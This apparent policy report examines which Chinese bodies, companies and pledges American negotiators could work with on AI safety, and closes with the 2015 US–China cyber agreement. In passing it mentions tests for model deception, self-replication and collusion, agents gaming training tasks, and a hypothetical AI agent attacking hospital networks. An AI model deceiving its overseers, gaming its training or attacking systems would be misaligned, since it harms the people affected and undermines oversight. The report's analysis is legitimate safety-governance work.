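TC260 matters most to a negotiator because regulators use what it writes. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to put its framework into practice only four months after the framework's first version, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-made content, took effect within the next nine months. TC260 also relies on outside experts, including staff from Alibaba and Huawei who worked on its 2025 framework. They know the technology well, but they would be helping to set the limits on their own companies' products.

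An American official could easily misidentify TC260's main technical partner, because the notices for the 2025 and 2026 AI safety governance frameworks name different institutions. CNCERT/CC organised the experts who drafted the 2025 framework, according to the official notice translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The notice for the 2026 version, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), instead names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre. It also mentions other, unnamed institutions, so CNCERT/CC may still have taken part.

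In 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. Asia Society thinks this would make BAAI's participation in talks awkward. The similarly named Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance opened in February 2025 under Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has also advised the UN on AI. The institute seems to share most of its researchers with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents the institute's risk tests, has 21 authors. Twenty of them give the institute as an affiliation, and 17 of those also give a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation.

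Some of these researchers already work with foreigners. Zeng, two CAICT employees and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being*. The Chinese researchers could explain a test to an American counterpart, but they would need the CAC or another regulator to require a company to take it.

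### CnAISDA and the institutes abroad

The association CnAISDA came out of the agencies' 2024 debate over an AI safety institute. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* reports that it appeared around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where a list of official side events called it the Chinese equivalent of such an institute. Its website, at first only in English, described it as representing China in dialogue with AI security researchers abroad. That gives it a claim to speak for Chinese researchers, but no mandate to negotiate for the government.

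The association's Chinese name calls it a "network", which is more accurate. Tsinghua University in Beijing provides its address and telephone number, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Its members include CAICT, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two institutes that organised its Paris event, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey made before China had an official institute, found that most of the members already did this kind of work.

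Britain and the United States created new government bodies for this work in late 2023, while Canada and France, like China, built on existing centres. The American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), cannot license a model or stop its release, so a new government body does not necessarily have more legal power than a network built on existing centres.

CAISI has an advantage in access to advanced models, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers have agreed to let it test. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, for classified tests of the models' hacking abilities. Asia Society finds no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with Chinese developers. CAISI also has a director who can assign staff to a problem, whereas CnAISDA apparently has nobody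 who could tell Shanghai AI Laboratory to drop its own research and examine a model overnight.

CnAISDA's future is uncertain too. In 2025 Geopolitechs expected China's proposed world AI organisation, which became WAICO, to replace it as the main Chinese body for AI safety. That looks less likely now that WAICO has put capacity-building first. Asia Society hopes that talks with Washington will push China to concentrate testing in a few CnAISDA members and give them more authority, which would make it much easier to find the right technical counterpart.

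### TC260's framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the closest thing China has to an official list of AI risks. The 2024 version divided risks into those that come from the technology itself, such as flawed algorithms, and those that come from how people use it. The 2025 version added wider effects on society, including lost jobs and heavy energy use, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

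The 2025 version pairs nearly 30 risks with countermeasures. To keep models from helping people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, it recommends leaving sensitive material on those subjects out of the training data. To prevent loss of control, it recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages and that systems have "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. It offers much less on open models. TC260 recognised that criminals could retrain them for harmful purposes, but the only countermeasure it proposed was stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying.

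The 2025 version also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on what people use the AI for, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The same model could get a low grade when it answers customers' questions for one shop and a high one when it helps run a power grid. The grades are a sensible way to decide how much care an application needs, but developers can't use them to determine which test result should stop a release.

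A high grade has no automatic consequences for an application. The EU's AI Act also sorts uses of AI by risk, as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes, but it attaches legal duties to the levels. TC260 leaves each industry's regulators to adapt its grades and decide what each grade requires. Within ten days of publishing the 2025 version, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading.

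TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps this structure and adds a long appendix on AI agents. Its preface says that AI is showing signs of improving itself, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction could escape human foresight and control. American officials worried about automated AI research could quote this passage to their Chinese counterparts. But a little further on, the framework calls promoting AI innovation the first priority.

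Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework also comes with a plan for testing. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside testers check the results and regulators carry out spot checks. China could use all three layers to carry out a promise to test frontier models.

These technical bodies are not ready yet. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said in the same report that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, for backdoors hidden in open-source components and for how well a model's safeguards work. Sheehan and Singer had found a year earlier that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one. Wang's remarks suggest that the system still lacked important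 parts when Xi went to the United States in September 2026.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further than TC260 in saying when a developer should stop. Its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published with Concordia AI in July 2025, uses two kinds of threshold. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), an earlier paper that set out the idea, says that basic testing is enough for models below the yellow line, while models above it need stricter safety measures. The title refers to the principle that safety should improve at the same pace as capability.

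To place a model, the laboratory considers where people will use it, who or what might cause harm and what the model can do. A model with some knowledge of dangerous viruses, for example, might be acceptable in a secure laboratory but not in a public app. The assessment puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Release the model as usual and keep monitoring it |
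| Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and control how people get access |
| Red | Suspend development, release or both until the risk is low enough |

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied this method to 18 Chinese and Western models. The tests covered hacking, biological and chemical dangers, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI agents. In one hacking test, a model had to get into a server and find hidden text. In the biology tests, models had to spot mistakes in laboratory instructions and answer questions about hazardous knowledge, and the testers recorded whether the models refused.

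No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow zone for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, and said a firmer answer would need a more detailed study of how an attack might happen. American officials would want a clear result on this subject more than on any other. The laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), reassessed five other areas but not biology and chemistry.

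The 2025 results are of little use for judging the newest models. The laboratory stopped adding models on 10 July 2025, when the list included OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, and AI has improved enormously since. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported in *AI Safety in China* that risk scores on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The platform is separate from the laboratory's tests, so this does not mean a model crossed one of the laboratory's red lines. Concordia AI is an independent organisation that can publish a warning but cannot make a developer act on it.

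The same is true of the laboratory. If its testers put an Alibaba model in the red zone, Alibaba would decide whether to suspend it unless a regulator stepped in. Some companies have made their own safety pledges, and one developer, Z.AI, worked with Concordia AI to adapt the laboratory's thresholds for open models. The resulting companion framework, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), adopts the red and yellow lines but recommends a wider margin of safety before release, because developers cannot restrict access or monitor misuse afterwards.

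TC260 could strengthen Chinese testing considerably by putting some of these thresholds into a standard that the CAC uses for filing. The laboratory and Concordia AI have already done part of the work, and TC260 is used to collecting technical advice from such institutions. The ministries would still have to agree on the limits.

### A warning at two in the morning

Suppose that at 2 a.m. in Beijing, early afternoon in Washington, American investigators find an AI agent breaking into hospital networks. It runs on a Chinese company's model in a Chinese data centre, and nobody knows whether a person told it to attack. The Americans want the company to stop the agent before more hospitals lose their records. The two governments have agreed on a line for such warnings.

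By mid-November 2026, neither government had said publicly who in Beijing would receive the message. A duty officer at the Foreign Ministry might not know whom to wake. CNCERT/CC would recognise an attack on a network more quickly, but it might not know whether it was allowed to treat the message as an official warning from another government. Beijing may lack a named office with staff on duty all night. Such an office would be cheap to set up.

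The office would then need a technical judgement. CNCERT/CC could probably trace the internet addresses and confirm that an attack was under way. Finding out why the agent was attacking would take more work, because the company would have to hand over its records and people who understand the model would have to read them. Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and Zeng's institute have such people, but there is no public sign that any of them keeps an emergency team on call. Asia Society also finds that China's technical institutions seem to lack the links with the police needed to test a model under secure conditions. Even if the experts came quickly, the Americans might have withheld some of their evidence to protect how they collected it.

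Officials in Beijing would also wonder whether the Americans were right that this was an accident. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned in May 2026 that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A government could also mistake a deliberate attack for a malfunction. If Chinese hackers were behind the attack, the Ministry of State Security might know and not want to tell the office handling the call.

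Ordering the company to switch off the agent would be the easiest step if the agent used a public service. The CAC and the police both supervise such companies, and a manager contacted by either would probably comply without asking which regulation applied. Deciding to give the order would be harder. If CNCERT/CC thought the evidence was strong but incomplete, it could advise its superiors at the CAC, but they might hesitate to shut down a large company's service based on an American's claim. No published rule sets how sure they must be or how long they may take.

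An order might also fail. The "circuit breakers" in TC260's framework are only a recommendation, so the company might have no quick way to stop one agent without cutting off thousands of other customers. If the attacker had downloaded an open model and was running it in a third country, the Chinese developer could not turn it off. It could publish a safer version, but as Tse and colleagues point out, an update to an open model helps only if its users install it. Beijing could at most share what the developer knew and let the Americans ask the third country for help.

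Finally, Beijing would have to reply. The duty office could send an acknowledgement within minutes if it had standing permission, since this would reveal nothing. A useful answer, such as "the agent belonged to a customer and the company has stopped it", would disclose information about a Chinese firm and its clients. The Foreign Ministry and the security agencies would want to check it first, and they would probably consult the leadership if the case was embarrassing. The Americans might not learn until morning or later whether anyone was acting. In the meantime, they might block traffic from the data centre or conclude that China was behind the attack.

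The two governments could find most of these gaps by rehearsing. Xiao proposed joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, in which each side could work through an invented incident with the people who would handle a real one. An exercise at night would show whether the telephone number worked and whether the person who answered could reach the CAC.

### What foreign inspectors could see

China can carry out an agreement in ways the United States cannot verify, for example if test results stay with the CAC. Verification requires evidence that foreign experts can examine, and the amount of such evidence depends on the kind of model.

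| What China promised | What Americans could check alone | What they would need China to show |
|---|---|---|
| An open model is safe enough to release | They could download and test the released model | Tests from before the release |
| A model behind an app has safeguards | They could ask it dangerous questions and record the answers | The model's internal workings; tests without the safeguards |
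| Developers test models they use only internally | Almost nothing | Proof that the model exists, and access to it |
| A company stopped a dangerous agent | Whether the attack had ended | The company's records and the cause |

Nothing in the first two rows requires an agreement. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Claude, GPT and Gemini models without an invitation, and American testers can examine Chinese models in the same way. They can go deeper with an open model, because they can study its parameters and try to remove its safeguards as a criminal would. China's preference for open models therefore makes it easy for foreigners to inspect them, though it also makes their release hard to control.

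Comparing tests would also be easier for the two countries than their political relations might lead one to expect. Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect AI, an open-source testing program from Britain's AI safety institute, in its 2025 evaluations. If American and Chinese testers ran the same questions on the same model with the same settings, a large difference in scores would be a reason to investigate. They would not have to exchange their most sensitive questions, and could begin with a less dangerous subject.

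Testing a released model cannot prove that its developer tested it before release. The developer could give the CAC a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if the file is altered, and the Americans could later compare it with the fingerprint of the model they downloaded. A match would show that the CAC's fingerprint came from the same version, but not that the tests were any good, so inspectors would also need the test records or permission to repeat the tests.

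In May 2026 Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges with the United States on incidents, evaluation methods and attempts to break a model's safeguards. But Cai said that China would not accept assessment rules that the United States had set alone. Chinese inspectors would presumably want the same access to AI companies in San Francisco that Americans asked for in Hangzhou. Asia Society notes that Chinese researchers have already argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system. It adds that Washington can easily read this argument as an attempt to get American technology.

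The United States has also become less open about its own testing. In June 2026, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of models while the government carried out the new executive order, which provides for a classified test of hacking abilities. Chinese officials could reasonably cite this as a reason not to open their own records.

Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors into its leading laboratories soon. To check models that a company keeps to itself, inspectors would have to know which computers the company used and examine the models running on them. The company would fear losing its most valuable secrets, and its government would fear revealing how it attacks and defends networks. A promise about such models would therefore depend almost entirely on trust, even if the CAC found a way to enforce it within China.

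## Chinese AI companies' safety pledges and the state's part in them

Developers know which models they have and what their own tests found, so American officials might hope to get promises directly from Chinese companies, without the ministries. Several companies have already made public safety pledges. A few joined one that the British and South Korean governments arranged, and more signed one from an industry alliance close to MIIT.

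### Two pledges

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Zhipu, a start-up now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. The organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand, as Singer reported in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), so the others probably chose to stay out or wait. Two more Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

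By then 17 companies had signed a domestic pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, a ByteDance subsidiary and DeepSeek, whose name appears as "DeepQuest" in one English translation. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was not among the 17.

The alliance dates from 2017 and drafted its first self-discipline pledge in 2019, according to New America's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (2019). Its members are technology companies and universities, but MIIT guides it. Its secretary-general, Yu Xiaohui, is also president of CAICT, the ministry's research institute. A company that signed the pledge therefore made a promise in front of people who advise one of its regulators.

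### What the two texts require

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Alliance commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training; consider results from outside testers | Have specialists try to make a model fail before each release or update; for large models, focus on reasoning, decisions and performance in fields such as medicine and finance |
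| Thresholds | Define which risks would be intolerable, give examples and monitor how close a model is to them | Define "realistic" baselines for risk |
| If a model crosses a threshold | Do not develop or deploy it unless safeguards can bring the risk down | No commitment |
| Disclosure | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025; report on progress; share sensitive details with trusted bodies such as the home government | Describe safety measures; tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries |
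| Open models | No specific commitment | Take "appropriate" safety measures |
| Data and infrastructure | Protect unreleased models from theft | Encrypt data, watch for tampering, test defences and prepare for emergencies |

Singer concluded from the similar wording that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one. The biggest difference is that Seoul signatories promised to hold back any model they cannot make safe enough. A company that signed only the alliance's text could find that its model helps people make a biological weapon and release it anyway without breaking a specific promise. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was not overregulating AI.

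The alliance's text is stronger on some practical matters. It covers updates as well as new models, and one clause calls for companies to decide in advance who is responsible in an emergency. A company that did so would at least have someone ready to take a call about a runaway agent, though the clause is about attacks on infrastructure rather than accidents caused by a model.

In July 2025 CAICT and several partners presented a revised text in Shanghai, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and called on companies to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk situations. The 2024 version included a useful call for research into "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, but the new one does not mention them. Neither version includes a threshold that would stop a release.

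The Seoul text also gives governments a role. It says companies should set their thresholds with advice from their home governments where appropriate, and in line with international agreements those governments have joined. It defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Z.ai is China.

### How the state guides companies

Chinese developers mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), which draws on conversations in China. What regulators ask for therefore strongly affects what companies test. The CAC has the most direct hold over companies because they must file with it to offer a chatbot to the public.

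Companies other than Alibaba and Huawei also help to write the rules. China's safety standard for generative AI, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 01.AI and MiniMax alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Working on a standard lets a company argue against tests it finds impractical, and lets officials learn what the company can do. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reported that MIIT and nine other bodies issued final measures in April 2026 that require companies to set up AI ethics committees.

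State money is another source of influence. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarises a report that DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan in 2026, including 30 billion from large institutional investors, among them the Chinese government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept full voting control, so the government could not outvote him, but he presumably wants to stay on good terms with it before the next funding round. Government offices and state-owned companies also buy AI services and can write safety requirements into their contracts. Two of the alliance's first signatories, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI company, belong to state-owned groups.

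The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation wherever at least three members work, and company law requires companies to accommodate its activities. In a private company this organisation does not normally run the business, and outsiders can seldom tell how much it affects a decision about a model. But it gives local Party officials a way to raise political concerns with the company without issuing an order.

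The state can also limit whom the companies meet. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The authorities reportedly worried that the travellers might reveal confidential information or that American officials might detain them. If that advice still applies, a DeepSeek engineer would need at least tacit approval to explain a safety test in Washington. An invitation to a meeting in Singapore or Geneva might be easier to accept.

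### What the companies have published

The simplest way to check whether a company has kept the Seoul pledge is to see if it has published a safety framework, which sets out the severe risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In October 2025, AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the pledge and that compliance among the others was patchy.

The most detailed later review is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine developers and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its seven reviewers included Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Five of the developers, all American, had published frameworks. Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the French company Mistral had not. Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments, so the failure to publish a framework is not limited to Chinese companies.

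The Index did not grade MiniMax or Moonshot. The table combines its findings on policies with later reports about particular models.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Signed alliance pledge in 2024 | Safety framework | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes, 2024 | Yes | None by June 2026 | Answered the Index's survey; delayed an open model for testing |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | None by June 2026 | Worked on stopping agents from gaming their training tasks |
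| Alibaba | No | Yes | None by June 2026 | Disclosed more than its peers about unwanted behaviour by its models |
| MiniMax | Yes, 2025 | Yes | None by October 2025 | Not graded |
| Moonshot | No | No | Not graded | Limited the use of Kimi for cyberattacks |

The Index's previous edition, on the Future of Life Institute's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), listed a published framework that Z.ai was putting into practice, but the 2026 edition states that no such framework exists. The reviewers may have corrected a mistake or applied a stricter standard. The framework for open models that Z.ai worked on with Concordia AI does not bind the company.

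All three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment. Overall, Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-minus and DeepSeek an F, while the best grade for any company was a C-plus. The reviewers criticised the Chinese companies for "complete passivity" in leaving long-term dangers to the government. But the Index relies on what companies publish or submit, so it would miss tests shown only to the CAC. The grades could therefore overlook some good work, although the filing tests deal mainly with content.

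American companies have not kept all their promises either. According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. A Chinese company could fairly ask why it should accept a stricter rule than theirs.

The alliance's pledge is harder to check because it sets no deadline and requires no single document. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek and some other important companies were missing from the July 2025 version. A reader objected in a comment that the July version was a plan for future work that nobody had yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had disclosed that same month how they had carried out the first version. CAICT's own notice partly supports the objection, since in it CAICT promises to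 work with signatories on further disclosures and tests. Outsiders still learn from such disclosures only what a company has chosen to report.

A large state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

The best example of restraint is Z.ai's decision in August 2026 to wait two weeks before releasing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3. The company said it was waiting because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking tests and arranged for selected security partners to examine the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register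 before using the companies' most capable hacking models.

Z.ai's delay gave defenders some time to prepare and allowed the kind of testing before release that both pledges ask for. But the company had fixed its length in advance, so it apparently expected to release the model whatever the partners found. A Seoul-style threshold would have made the release depend on the results.

### Early policy or publicity?

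Singer thinks the alliance's pledge may be a first draft of regulation. In 2019 and 2020 the alliance's working groups, led by CAICT officials, produced recommendations and a joint pledge that became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In this reading, signing lets companies try out a requirement while officials find out whether it works. The ministry's part in the alliance makes the pledge more likely to lead to regulation than one from a purely private group.

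China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more sceptical and calls the pledge an example of "imagined convergence" between China and the West. Part of the problem is that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for anything from leaked data to politically unwelcome answers. CAICT changed its English title from "Safety Commitments" in 2024 to "Security and Safety Commitments" in 2025, while the Chinese term stayed the same. An American who read "safety testing" as a search for catastrophic risks could easily expect too much of the pledge.

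Both readings fit part of the evidence. The pledge commits each company to having people responsible for safety, which resembles the later rule on ethics committees, although the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) had been pushing for ethics review well before the pledge. Regulators have also moved towards testing for biological misuse and loss of control. They have not yet required companies to hold back models above a set level of danger, and the alliance never asked for that. So the pledge seems to give a fair idea of what regulators may soon require, but little idea of how companies would behave if safety became expensive. There is no known public penalty for breaking the pledge, and a company that ignored it would mainly risk annoying MIIT.

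### A promise that Beijing opposed

Suppose DeepSeek promised American officials not to release a model that failed an agreed biology test. It could probably keep this promise even if the NDRC wanted Chinese industry to have the model quickly. Liang controls the company, and no published rule forces a developer to release its best models. Pressure could still come through investors, state customers or a private request from a Party official.

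DeepSeek would have much more trouble with a promise to give something to foreigners. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Chinese officials met AI companies in July 2026 to discuss limits on exports of advanced models. They raised the possibility of treating leaks of model technology as an offence under the National Security Law, and of restricting who may fund AI start-ups. If such leaks became an offence, an engineer who sent an unreleased model to an American laboratory for testing would be taking a serious personal risk.

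The export controls proposed in October would cover putting a restricted model on servers abroad but not its use over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). American testers could therefore still query a model hosted in Hangzhou without DeepSeek exporting it. The CAC or the Ministry of State Security might object even to that, and a company that needs the CAC's approval for its next chatbot would be unlikely to argue.

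On 22 October 2026, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed state registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). A company's promise to keep publishing a model's weights would depend on the rules continuing to allow it. China may introduce different levels of control for open models according to their risk, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

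Companies have some influence over these rules. Trivium China discussed reported talks between the Commerce Ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls. The October proposal's lenient treatment of open models would suit all three companies. Their lobbying may have contributed to that leniency, though Beijing had its own reasons to keep Chinese models popular abroad.

American companies cannot always keep promises to foreigners either. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. But an American company is freer to refuse its government publicly. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted military use of its models, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese developer publicly refusing the PLA.

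American negotiators would still benefit from talking to Chinese companies. Z.ai's engineers could explain which tests they can finish in two weeks and which would delay a release for months. The negotiators could then ask the CAC to require a test they knew was practical.

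## Earlier US–China cyber and maritime agreements

China made security promises to the United States long before the AI talks began, on encounters between ships and aircraft from 1998 onwards and on hacking in 2015. Different Chinese bodies handled the two subjects, so the results give a rough idea of how much the choice of counterpart matters. If the choice of counterpart mattered most, China would have kept its promises best when the people in charge of the ships or the hackers took part in negotiating them.

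### An envoy from the security system

In 2013 the two governments started a Cyber Working Group, which the US State Department described as "civilian-military", according to The Washington Times (2014). Less than a year later, in May 2014, the US Justice Department charged five PLA officers with stealing trade secrets from American companies. China suspended the group the same day, according to Xinhua's *China suspends cyber working group activities with US* (2014).

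The PLA had contributed little to such talks anyway. Segal notes in *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge* (2022) that the officers who attended came from the PLA's foreign affairs office, not from cyber operations. In 2014 the Pentagon briefed PLA officials on its doctrine for offensive cyber operations, hoping to convince them that it was showing restraint. The PLA gave no briefing in return.

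By August 2015, US officials were reportedly preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from stolen American technology, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). Xi was due in Washington the following month for a state visit, which sanctions would have overshadowed.

Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, a Politburo member and head of the Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, which oversees the police, the courts and the Ministry of State Security. Meng came as Xi's special envoy from 9 to 12 September, according to The American Presidency Project's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015). He met Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson, FBI director James Comey, national security adviser Susan Rice and officials from several other departments. The two sides reached "substantial agreement" in an all-night session, according to press reports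 that Fortune (2015) summarised, and the Americans put the sanctions on hold.

Meng was about as good a counterpart as American negotiators could have hoped for on most of the subject. He had Xi's mandate, a high Party rank and authority over the civilian security services. A diplomat could have offered much less. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) notes that the Foreign Ministry has no direct authority over cyber work. But Meng did not control the PLA, and the hackers the Americans had charged were PLA officers.

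### The promise on commercial theft

Obama and Xi announced the result on 25 September. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies a competitive advantage. This left both free to spy for national security, which American officials considered normal. The promise ruled out an activity without naming agencies, so it covered the PLA as well as the police. The words "knowingly support" also covered hackers whom an agency hired or protected.

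The leaders set up two forums to follow the promise up, and gave them to different parts of the Chinese state.

| | Cybercrime dialogue | Experts group on norms |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Requests for help with hacking cases; cybercrime | Rules for how states should behave in cyberspace |
| Chinese lead | Guo Shengkun, state councillor and minister of public security | Wang Qun, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department |
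| American lead | The attorney general and the homeland security secretary | The State Department's cyber coordinator |
| Chinese military | Not on the list of participants | Defence ministry officials attended |
| Meetings under Obama | December 2015, June 2016, December 2016 | May 2016 |

At the first meeting of Guo's dialogue, the two sides agreed on guidelines for what a request for help should contain and how quickly the other side should answer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). They also planned an exercise for the following spring, in which officials would work through invented incidents to learn who on the other side could do what. Chinese experts proposed much the same for AI in 2026.

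The leaders had also promised a hotline for urgent cases. According to the Observer Research Foundation, the Ministry of Public Security reported in August 2016, eleven months after the announcement, that the hotline was running. By that standard, the 2026 incident channel for AI was not late in mid-November, less than two months after it was announced.

The experts group did worse, although more of the relevant bodies were represented. China Daily's *China, US talk cyber standards* (2016) reported that officials from the defence ministry, the CAC, MIIT and the police ministry accompanied Wang. Xinhua's *China, US discuss intl norms of state behavior in cyberspace* (2016) reported that the two sides agreed to meet again within six months, but Segal records no second meeting. The diplomats did not command any hackers, which probably hindered the talks. Their subject was also harder than that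 of the police, who in both countries wanted to catch fraudsters. Chinese officials disliked discussing how the law of war applies to cyberspace because they thought it would help to make cyberspace a battlefield.

### The missing army

The Justice Department's list of Chinese participants in Guo's first meeting includes Meng's commission and six government bodies, among them the Ministry of State Security, but not the PLA or the defence ministry. *Lingering Questions over the U.S.–China Cyber Affirmation* (Mattis, 2015) describes this as a serious weakness, because neither the police nor the Ministry of State Security may enter a PLA compound to investigate or arrest anyone. If the FBI had traced a theft to a military building in Shanghai, Guo could have accepted the complaint but could not have sent officers inside.

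Washington's own choices may be part of the reason. The attorney general and Johnson led the American side, and PLA officers were unlikely to have wanted to meet with the Justice Department, which had charged five of their colleagues.

Mattis nevertheless thought the PLA would obey if Xi meant what he had said. He reasoned that a sharp drop in hacking should be visible within weeks, because the PLA was one of the biggest thieves and reliably followed the Party's commands. If hacking did not drop, the most likely explanation would be that Xi had never intended to keep the promise.

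### The fall in intrusions

Hacking did drop sharply. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, covers 72 groups that probably worked from China or for Chinese interests. It counts 262 network intrusions by these groups from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. Intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

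The decline in intrusions began in mid-2014, more than a year before Meng flew to Washington, so it is hard to credit it to his deal. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought that Beijing might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment. It attributed the decline as a whole to Xi's military and political reforms, the publicity that Chinese hackers had attracted, and American pressure.

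FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw, mostly on its customers' networks. Its figures would have missed hackers who continued but hid their work better, and Segal reports that some experts suspected this was happening. In November 2015 the top US counterintelligence official, Bill Evanina, said he had "no indication" from American companies that anything had changed. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but more focused. In spring 2016, for instance, three Chinese groups broke into four companies that make semiconductors or the chemicals for them, though FireEye did not see them take any data.

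Still, a fall of about 90% is too large to be only an illusion. The journalist David Sanger, quoted in China Digital Times (2016), also reported that American intelligence officials had some evidence that the PLA was stealing less for state-owned companies. So the PLA seems to have cut back even though it was not part of the dialogue, and Mattis's confidence in its obedience was probably justified. The same officials told Sanger that much of the hacking had moved to China's intelligence agencies.

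### The return

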